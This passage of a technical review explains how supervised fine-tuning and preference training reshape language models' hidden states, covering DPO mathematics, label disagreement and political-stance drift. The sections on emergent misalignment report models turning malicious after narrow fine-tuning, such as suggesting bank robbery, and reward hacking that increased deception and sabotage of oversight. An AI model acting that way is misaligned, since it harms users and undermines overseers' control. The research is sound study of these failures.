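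These interventions are causal evidence that the chat model's refusals use directions already in the base dictionary. They do not rule out new features, because a dictionary trained on the base model cannot contain any. Dictionaries trained on the chat models reconstructed those models' hidden states better than the base dictionary did. The chat models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the study doesn't show which stage changed the features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* gives separate evidence, from crosscoders, that supervised fine-tuning repurposed shared features for reasoning and suppressed some features specific to the base model.

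### Insecure code and broad misalignment

If fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its existing features, a narrow set of targets could affect a feature that matters in many other contexts. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the rate of such answers was about 20 per cent in GPT-4o and 50 per cent in GPT-4.1.

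In a control, the user gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code, and the broad effect was much weaker even though the code was no safer. Insecure code suggests a careless or malicious author when it answers an ordinary request, but it is helpful when the user wants it for a security lesson.

A small calculation shows how strong this difference can be. Suppose one author in 100 is malicious, and that malicious authors answer ordinary requests with insecure code 90 per cent of the time, while others do so 3 per cent of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability that the author is malicious from 1 to about 23 per cent, and a second raises it to about 90 per cent. If the user asks for insecure code and both kinds of author supply it equally often, the probability stays at 1 per cent. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and needn't perform this calculation, but the example separates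 the literal target, the code, from what the code implies about its author.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, varied the answers instead of the requests. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. The result also held in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the misalignment did not come only from undoing learned refusals.

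Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, without written target answers, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice. The model again became broadly misaligned, although it received only a single number as feedback on each answer. They suggest that such a simple signal works because it draws on a representation the model already has. The effect was weaker in more natural settings. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is scored) on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not produce broad misalignment.

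### Persona features and shared directions

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for pretraining text, to find what narrow fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 of the features whose activity had increased most. They then added each selected feature's direction to the original model's hidden states to see whether it caused misaligned answers.

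Ten features passed this test. The most effective was the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, with the strength limited so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. Because the effect works in both directions, it is good evidence that the feature helps control the behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates misalignment through this feature alone. As with *Feature Drift*, a dictionary learned from pretraining text is much more likely to reveal old features than new ones.

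Anna Soligo and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 without a dictionary. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that they made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned by training only nine very small additions to its weights. They then subtracted the original model's average hidden states from the misaligned model's to get a single direction. Adding this direction to the original model caused up to 50 per cent of its answers to be misaligned, and deleting it from the fine-tuned model removed the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models trained on different narrow datasets converged on nearly the same direction. It also reports that Soligo's group later argued that the broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one.

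In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose a mechanism based on overlapping features, which does not require the model to infer anything about an author. A model has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If the direction for bad medical advice has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for malice, moving a hidden state 10 units along the first also moves it 3 units along the second. In models from the Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss families, they found that features linked to the training data lay close to features linked to harmful behaviour. This may be the author-based explanation at another level, since pretraining could have placed these features close together because the same kinds of author write text with both.

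Other evidence suggests that the structure exists before narrow fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would become, using its activations before that training or even those of the pretrained model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model reduced this to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the direction, but the original direction could still have been partly effective after a modest rotation.

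The misaligned behaviour may be less stable than these directions suggest. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 benign examples was enough to reverse misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports rapid recovery at first, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training responses. After the researchers equalized the lengths, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. They found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of the misalignment. Steering can show that a direction can cause misalignment in one model, but not that every misaligned model relies on it.

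### The same answers with a different instruction

Inoculation prompting tests the role of context more systematically than the educational control. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) kept the training questions and answers but added an instruction to show an unwanted trait. They removed the instruction when they tested the model.

In one simple experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. They compared three versions of the training data, all with the same target answers. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

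Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. Training with the next-token loss raises the score of each target token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt, this factor is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the factor falls to 0.05.

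The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment from insecure code and from reward hacking, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The prompt also worked on a dataset of unusual tastes in art, music and books, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. That dataset had caused misalignment although none of its answers was harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still "perceives" malice in such answers, but they infer this from the prompt's success, and the explanation needs more direct evidence from hidden states.

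A prompt describing subtle errors in the model's code prevented most of the broad effect, but a nearly identical prompt without that description did not. In another test, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. The effect of a prompt therefore depends on what the model already associates with its words, even when the training answers are the same.

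These experiments show that changing the context changes how a model generalizes, because the researchers controlled the context directly. They mostly measured outputs, so they do not show which internal features the inoculation affected. Inoculation also separates traits imperfectly. A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models with feedback that favoured playful, brief answers. Models that were asked for brevity during training kept most of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity, but in some other combinations the instruction had too strong an effect or the opposite of the intended one.

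An inoculated model may also keep the broad trait and show it only in some contexts. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out misaligned answers on other subjects, though that sentence had not appeared in training. *Knowingly Wrong* cites later work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculated models passed general tests but remained misaligned on prompts that resembled their training data.

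## How a preference label acts on a model's hidden states

A preference loss depends only on how the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers compare, unlike the loss in supervised fine-tuning. Training can lower this loss by making the chosen answer more likely or the rejected one less likely. It can even make both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

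### From a choice to a loss

RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

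*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual reward model in RLHF as a fine-tuned language model with an extra linear layer that computes the score from the final hidden state $h$. If $u$ is the vector of that layer's weights, the score is $u \cdot h$. Each label then pushes the chosen answer's hidden state along $u$ and the rejected answer's in the opposite direction, and $u$ is the same for every pair in the data.

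The second stage of RLHF looks for the language model $\pi$ with the highest average score, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage. The best solution has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the score as $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the two language models. This gives the DPO loss for one pair:

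$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

The margin $m$ measures how much the model has shifted towards the chosen answer since training began. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 2 per cent and the rejected one 1 per cent, and the trained model gives them 3 and 0.5 per cent. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has tripled from 2 to 6, so $m$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

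### The push on one hidden state

The effect on hidden states is easiest to calculate when both answers are single tokens, such as "Yes" and "No". Both follow the same prompt, so the model computes one final hidden state $h$ and scores each token $v$ by $w_v \cdot h$, where $w_v$ is that token's output vector. The log-probability of a token is its score minus a normalizing term, which is the same for every token. The term cancels in the margin, leaving

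$$m = (w_c - w_r)\cdot h - \text{constant},$$

where the constant comes from the reference model. The direction in which $h$ has to move to lower the loss fastest, which is the negative of the gradient, is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(w_c - w_r).$$

Suppose the chosen token has the output vector (1, 0) and the rejected token has (0.8, 0.6), with $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of training the margin is 0, so $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. The difference between the vectors is (0.2, −0.6), so the push is 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.2, −0.6) = (0.01, −0.03). Swapping the labels reverses the push to (−0.01, 0.03).

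The preference loss doesn't push the hidden state along (1.8, 0.6), the sum of the two output vectors, because moving in that direction would raise both tokens' scores by the same amount and leave the loss unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen token instead pushes the hidden state towards $w_c$ and away from the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities, so the push also depends on the rest of the vocabulary.

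The gradient on the hidden states shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to about 0.27 at 10 nats and less than 0.01 at 50. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this factor out could cause a model to produce degenerate text.

This calculation treats the hidden state as a free variable, as the theory of neural collapse does. In training, all prompts share the same weights, so the hidden state may not move exactly in the direction the calculation gives.

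### Long answers

When answers contain many tokens, each answer has its own series of hidden states once their texts differ. Training pushes the hidden state before each token of the chosen answer towards that token's output vector and away from the average output vector the model predicts at that point. It pushes the rejected answer's hidden states in the opposite way. If the answers are "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the pushes for the first five words cancel, and the label affects only the hidden state just before the city's name.

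Two independently written answers often diverge within a few words, and the same factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ then multiplies the gradient at every later position. If a person rejects a 200-word answer because of one false date, training lowers the probability of its true sentences too.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, calculate the combined push on a shift that moves every hidden state in both answers by the same amount. For a loss that uses the average log-probability per token, it is

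$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad g_y = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \Big(w_{y_t} - \sum_v p_t(v)\,w_v\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives token $v$ there. DPO uses sums over tokens instead of averages. With one-token answers, the weighted averages in $g_c$ and $g_r$ are identical and cancel, which gives the earlier formula. In long answers they come from different contexts and generally do not cancel.

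### What one comparison leaves open

Because a preference label leaves out the rater's reasons, a model can fit it by favouring any feature that differs between the answers, such as length or accuracy. Other pairs can help narrow down which feature explains the preferences, for example if raters prefer a short accurate answer to a long false one. But if the longer answer is always the more accurate one in the data, more comparisons of the same kind can't separate the two features.

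A comparison also doesn't determine how much probability the model gives to answers outside the pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can have the lowest possible DPO loss while distributing probability arbitrarily among answers that never appear in the data. For example, a model that gives the chosen answer 40 per cent and the rejected one 10 per cent has the same loss as one that gives them 4 and 1 per cent. The second model leaves 95 per cent for other answers, which could be better or worse than either.

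### Annotators with different criteria

Labels from many people can also conflict. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer A to answer B, the average push on the hidden state in the one-token case is

$$\beta\,\big(p - \sigma(\beta m)\big)\,(w_A - w_B),$$

where $m$ is now the margin in favour of A. At the start of training, a 60 per cent majority produces only a fifth of the push that unanimous annotators would. The push reaches zero when $\sigma(\beta m)$ equals $p$. Kim and colleagues prove a more general version, in which one training step raises an answer's probability if it wins more often in the data than the model currently implies.

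Training a model to match the annotators' 60 per cent can give A a probability far above 60 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push disappears at a margin of about 4.05 nats. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, the trained model would produce A about 58 times as often as B, even though 40 per cent of annotators preferred B. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference model can cause such distortions even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse. Disagreement is common enough for this to matter. In two data collections they cite, trained labellers disagreed with one another or with researchers on between a fifth and two-fifths of comparisons.

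Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that, with more than two answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on labels pooled across hidden contexts ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a separate adjustable score for every answer.

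Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others in a direct vote, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of these voting-like effects, lists this as a known weakness that preference training inherits from the Borda rule.

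The majority's preferences can also lead a model to omit information that a minority needs. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, users of a college-admissions chatbot label which answers they find helpful. Most users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on the pooled labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

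When raters use different criteria, their pooled labels still contain some evidence of the conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether an answer refused a harmful request. The data did not show which criterion applied to each pair. A model that estimated a distribution of possible scores for each answer could identify answers on which the two criteria conflicted, because a distribution can express uncertainty that a single score cannot.

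### Distinctions that models learn faster

Preference labels have a larger effect when they match a difference that is already large in the model's hidden states. Im and Li (2024) studied this in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, using prompts that ask a model whether it would say a given statement. For each of many personality traits and beliefs, they had 500 statements that fit and 500 that did not. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B, a base model, to prefer "Yes" to "No" for the statements that fit and "No" to "Yes" for the others.

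Im and Li trained only the output vectors and left the hidden states fixed. At the start of training, a statement with hidden state $h$ changes the difference $w_{\mathrm{Yes}} - w_{\mathrm{No}}$ in proportion to $h$ if its label is "Yes" and to $-h$ if its label is "No". With equal numbers of each, the total change is proportional to $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, the average hidden state of the "Yes" statements minus that of the "No" statements, so whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. They call the distance between these averages preference distinguishability. Statements about agreeableness formed two clearly separated groups, while those about total utilitarianism, a moral theory, overlapped more.

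When a model learns several behaviours together, the more distinguishable ones dominate the early updates. Suppose the difference between averages is (4, 0) for one behaviour and (0, 1) for another, and the data contain equal numbers of examples of both. The first update is proportional to the mean of these differences, (2, 0.5). The average improvement on each behaviour is proportional to the dot product of (2, 0.5) with that behaviour's difference, which is 8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first initially improves 16 times as much.

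In Im and Li's experiments, the loss fell faster and the output vectors moved further for more distinguishable behaviours. When they trained two behaviours together, the one with the higher predicted priority improved faster. Their main theorem gives only an upper bound on how far the weights can move. A second theorem guarantees a minimum rate of improvement for a limited time, if the hidden states within each group do not vary too much.

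This result fits the view that preference labels select among distinctions a model already represents, but the hidden states were fixed, so training could only use existing distinctions. The result shows how existing geometry affects what a model learns from preferences, but it cannot show how preference training changes that geometry. It also compares different groups of prompts rather than chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt.

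### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Similarity between two answers can also lead training to make the chosen one less likely. In the earlier one-token example, the push of (0.01, −0.03) raises the score of the chosen token by 0.01 and lowers that of the rejected one by 0.01. Suppose a third token has the output vector (0, −1), so its score rises by 0.03. If the model initially gave the chosen, rejected and third tokens probabilities of 40, 10 and 50 per cent, moving the hidden state by this push changes them to about 39.7, 9.7 and 50.6 per cent. The loss has fallen even though the chosen token's probability has too.

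Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Words that gained probability |
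|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |

Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to another spelling of the chosen word, but the probability can also move to a word with the opposite meaning. "No" and "Never" have similar output vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the negative meaning they share, and the resulting vector may point towards "Yes".

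For longer answers, hidden states matter as well. All contexts use the same output vectors, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer's tokens also affects the chosen answer, and the effect is larger when their hidden states are similar. Razin and colleagues derived a score for this risk, again treating hidden states as free variables. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden states used to predict the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

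$$H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. In a test of this prediction, the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, were ranked by score, and models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. In every model, the chosen answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden states alone predicted the fall.

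In a more practical test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two instruction-tuned models refuse more unsafe requests. The models had generated the answers themselves, and for over 70 per cent of requests both the chosen and the rejected answer were refusals. Training instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers also prevented it, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues note that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO usually works well.

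Kim and colleagues found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely. When they trained on many pairs, many chosen answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between answers. The two studies are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured one step, while Razin and colleagues followed training for longer. In the three-token example, the chosen token would also have gained probability if the third token had started out unlikely.

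### A shift shared by chosen and rejected answers

A preference loss depends only on differences between scores, so a change that affects both answers equally can grow without raising the loss. Li and colleagues found such a change in the hidden states of many language models. They ran each model on the same text before and after preference training and subtracted the earlier final hidden state at every position $t$ from the later one. They split this difference into two parts:

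$$h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{base}} = \bar{b} + r_t.$$

The common-mode offset $\bar{b}$ is the difference averaged over all positions in each answer, then over a sample of rejected answers, usually 80. The residual $r_t$ is the part of the difference specific to position $t$.

Training moved the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers in nearly the same direction. The offset for chosen answers had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.996 with the offset for rejected answers. The direction also varied little across prompts. In each of six runs, the offsets of individual rejected answers had a median cosine above 0.97 with their mean.

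Most of the experiments used a loss that ranks answers by their average log-probability per token, without a reference model. Li and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how serious their physical consequences would be. The trained model scored the best response highest on 99.5 per cent of 600 new lists. But 96 per cent of the samples it generated were degenerate, nearly all of them repetitions of "textt", a token to which the base model had assigned an extremely low probability.

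To find out why the loss had not prevented this, they added only the offset to the base model's hidden states and measured how the scores of new answers changed. The scores in the table are in nats per token. The last column is the average absolute change in the margin, so it can exceed the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model, data and loss | Length of offset | Chosen score | Rejected score | Change in margin |
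|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, driving, per-token | 93 | −65.1 | −65.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback, per-token | 84 | −14.5 | −15.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback, per-token | 282 | −26.0 | −27.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, per-token | 109 | −29.2 | −30.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback, DPO | 14 | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.03 |

All four runs with the per-token loss collapsed. In these runs, the offset lowered both scores by about 15 to 65 nats but changed the margin by only 0.2 to 2.7. A fall of 15 nats divides a token's probability by about three million. The loss depends on the margin, so it barely changed. The offset had a cosine of at most 0.16 with the direction that would change the margin fastest in the base model.

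The offset causes repetition because it adds a fixed amount, $w_v \cdot \bar{b}$, to the score of each token $v$ at every position. Once the token that gains most overtakes the more sensible tokens the base model favored, it can score highest almost everywhere. The tokens that ended up repeating had typically started 17 to 39 nats behind.

Fourteen of 17 base-model lineages, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collapsed under the per-token loss within six times the standard amount of training. Twelve settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B mostly cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Llama-3.2-3B did not collapse even with six times the standard training. Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B did not collapse either, but their training was only half as long.

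Four interventions tested whether the offset was responsible:

- **Separating the two parts.** Adding the offset alone to the base model's hidden states made the repeated token the most likely one at nearly every position in the rejected answers. Adding the residual alone rarely did.
- **Hiding the offset from the loss.** During training, the researchers subtracted the offset from the hidden states used to score rejected answers, so the loss could no longer fall because of it. In the main Llama-2 setting, the offset remained long but turned away from the output vectors, and the model did not collapse.
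- **Adding the offset to a healthy model.** This made the untreated base model repeat the token on every test prompt, while random shifts of the same length did not.
- **Removing the offset's effect.** Subtracting half of what the offset added to the token scores of the collapsed Llama-2 model reduced degenerate answers from 100 per cent to none on 60 prompts.

Together, these results are strong causal evidence that the offset drives the collapse in the settings tested. The specific token repeated is less important. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the offset that pointed towards "textt", the model collapsed onto another token. Removing the offset's effect let the model continue text normally, but it had never learned the required answer format.

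Standard DPO also built an offset, but it did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the margin each loss requires. The push falls to about 1 per cent of its starting value when $\beta$ times the margin reaches 5. With the per-token loss and $\beta = 0.12$, this takes a margin of about 42 nats per token. With DPO and $\beta = 0.1$, it takes 50 nats over the whole answer, or about 0.3 per token for answers of average length in these data. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not stop the collapse, so the reference model does not explain why DPO avoided it.

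Nearly all of these runs also started from base models, whereas developers normally apply preference training after supervised fine-tuning. The runs that started from a fine-tuned model used SimPO, another loss based on per-token averages, and no single token came to dominate. With the longer training, however, the offset more than doubled in length, and two reward models scored the original model's answers higher about two-thirds of the time.

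An offset is not specific to preference labels, because supervised fine-tuning can also produce one. As a control, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only to reproduce the chosen driving responses. This produced an offset of length 56, with a cosine of 0.99 between chosen and rejected answers, but the offset raised no token's score by more than 3.4 and caused no collapse. The preference loss does affect the offset's direction and how far it grows.

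If preference training adds the same vector to every hidden state, comparisons of the model before and after training can be misleading. The distances between hidden states stay the same, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) based on ordinary distance would miss the change, even if the vector were very long. The added vector could also sharply lower the cosine similarity between the old and new hidden states, even if the model represented the difference between chosen and rejected answers exactly as before. A control model fine-tuned only on the chosen answers would help show how much of such a change comes from the preference labels.

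## Different preference labels, and different base models under the same labels

A researcher can relabel a preference pair without changing its text by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Two copies of a language model trained on the two versions get the same prompts and answers, so a consistent difference between them must come from the labels. Among experiments on language models, this is the closest equivalent to relabeling the same photographs.

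The opposite experiment changes the base model and keeps the same pairs and labels. Researchers have run both experiments, but they have nearly always measured the trained models' answers rather than their hidden states.

### Pairs that differ in style and pairs that differ in stance

Swapping preference labels can teach a model about a property only if the two answers differ on it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that this matters a great deal for opinions. They did supervised fine-tuning on four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises. They then applied three kinds of preference training: PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, which drops the reference model and trains the model to score the chosen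 answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

At many points during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

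Supervised fine-tuning had the clearest effect, and it came early. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When it was trained on Alpaca, the neutral share hardly changed and the supportive share rose by 15 points. This difference matches the training data, in which about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

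Preference training on ordinary data generally had less effect. The table shows how many percentage points the supportive share gained from training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for DPO's effect on support but not for the 27-point change. They attribute the general stability to the content of the preference pairs. In UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, another public dataset, the chosen and rejected answers usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Most of these labels therefore carry little information about which stance to prefer on immigration or abortion.

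To test this explanation, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models with the supportive answers marked as chosen and others with the labels swapped. In the smaller Llama model, DPO with supportive answers chosen raised support for immigration by 53 points. With the labels swapped, opposition grew but did not become the most common stance. SimPO raised support by only 15 points when supportive answers were chosen. PPO left support unchanged under one set of labels and lowered it by 2 points under the other.

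Bhatia and colleagues attribute the uneven result under DPO to the reference model, which they think keeps the trained model near its starting stance. Arithmetic may explain part of the unevenness. Suppose a model starts with the stances in the first row, and training multiplies the chosen stance's weight by $e$, about 2.7, and divides the rejected stance's weight by the same amount.

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
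|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Supportive answers chosen | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| Opposing answers chosen | 28% | 38% | 34% |

Support rises 23 points in one model, and opposition rises 24 in the other. The labels have equal and opposite effects on the odds, but only the first model ends with a dominant stance, because opposition starts much lower than support. An uneven change in answers does not necessarily mean that the labels changed the model's representations unevenly.

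### Mixed labels

Real preference data contain disagreement, so a complete swap is an extreme case. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture of labels in steps of 10 per cent. They used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups of respondents usually gave different answers. The three pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

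For the party comparison, they kept 200 questions and trained on half of them, rewording each in 25 ways to get 2,500 examples. Each DPO pair consisted of the most common Democratic answer and the most common Republican answer, and only the label marking which one was chosen differed between versions of the data.

The experiments used three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Each first had supervised fine-tuning, mainly so that it would reply with the number of an option. Some models were then trained with DPO, some with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, and some with both, in either order. In GRPO, the model generated eight answers to a question, and a program rewarded those that matched a target answer. The target was the Democratic answer in a set proportion of cases.

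The main measure was the agreement score. If a model gives the typical Democratic answer to $n_D$ questions and the typical Republican answer to $n_R$, the score is

$$\frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}.$$

After balanced supervised fine-tuning, Llama's agreement score was 0.75 when DPO used 60 per cent Democratic labels and 0.24 when it used 40 per cent. The trained models exaggerated the majority in their data, as expected from the theory of preference collapse.

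Some exaggeration comes from counting only a model's top answer. If each of a question's 25 versions independently had a 60 per cent chance of a Democratic label, about 85 per cent of questions would have a Democratic majority. A model that learned the exact proportion for every question would still give the Democratic answer to 85 per cent of them. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the probabilities the models gave to every option, which reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it. It mostly disappeared when they trained and tested the models with written reasoning before each answer.

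The labels also affected answers to the 100 party questions that had no version in the training data, although less strongly. Reversing the order of the options mostly reversed the effect of the labels, so it is doubtful that the models had learned something general about the two parties' views.

Suppose a question offers "1. Agree" and "2. Disagree", and the labels favour disagreeing. Training can then strengthen the link between the question and the number 2. If the test lists "Disagree" first, a model that still answers 2 is now choosing "Agree". Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, especially in models that had been through a second or third stage. Even the new questions do not rule out a habit of choosing answers by number. In the religion data, the evangelical answer had the higher number in 67 per cent of the training questions, so a general tendency to choose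 higher numbers would look like a religious preference.

Sensitivity to the order of the options is common, and the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of these models also changed many of their answers when the options were reversed. But this sensitivity makes it unclear what the labels changed inside the models. They could have strengthened a representation of political opinion, or only the connection between certain questions and certain numerals, and we can't determine which from agreement scores.

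### What earlier labels leave behind

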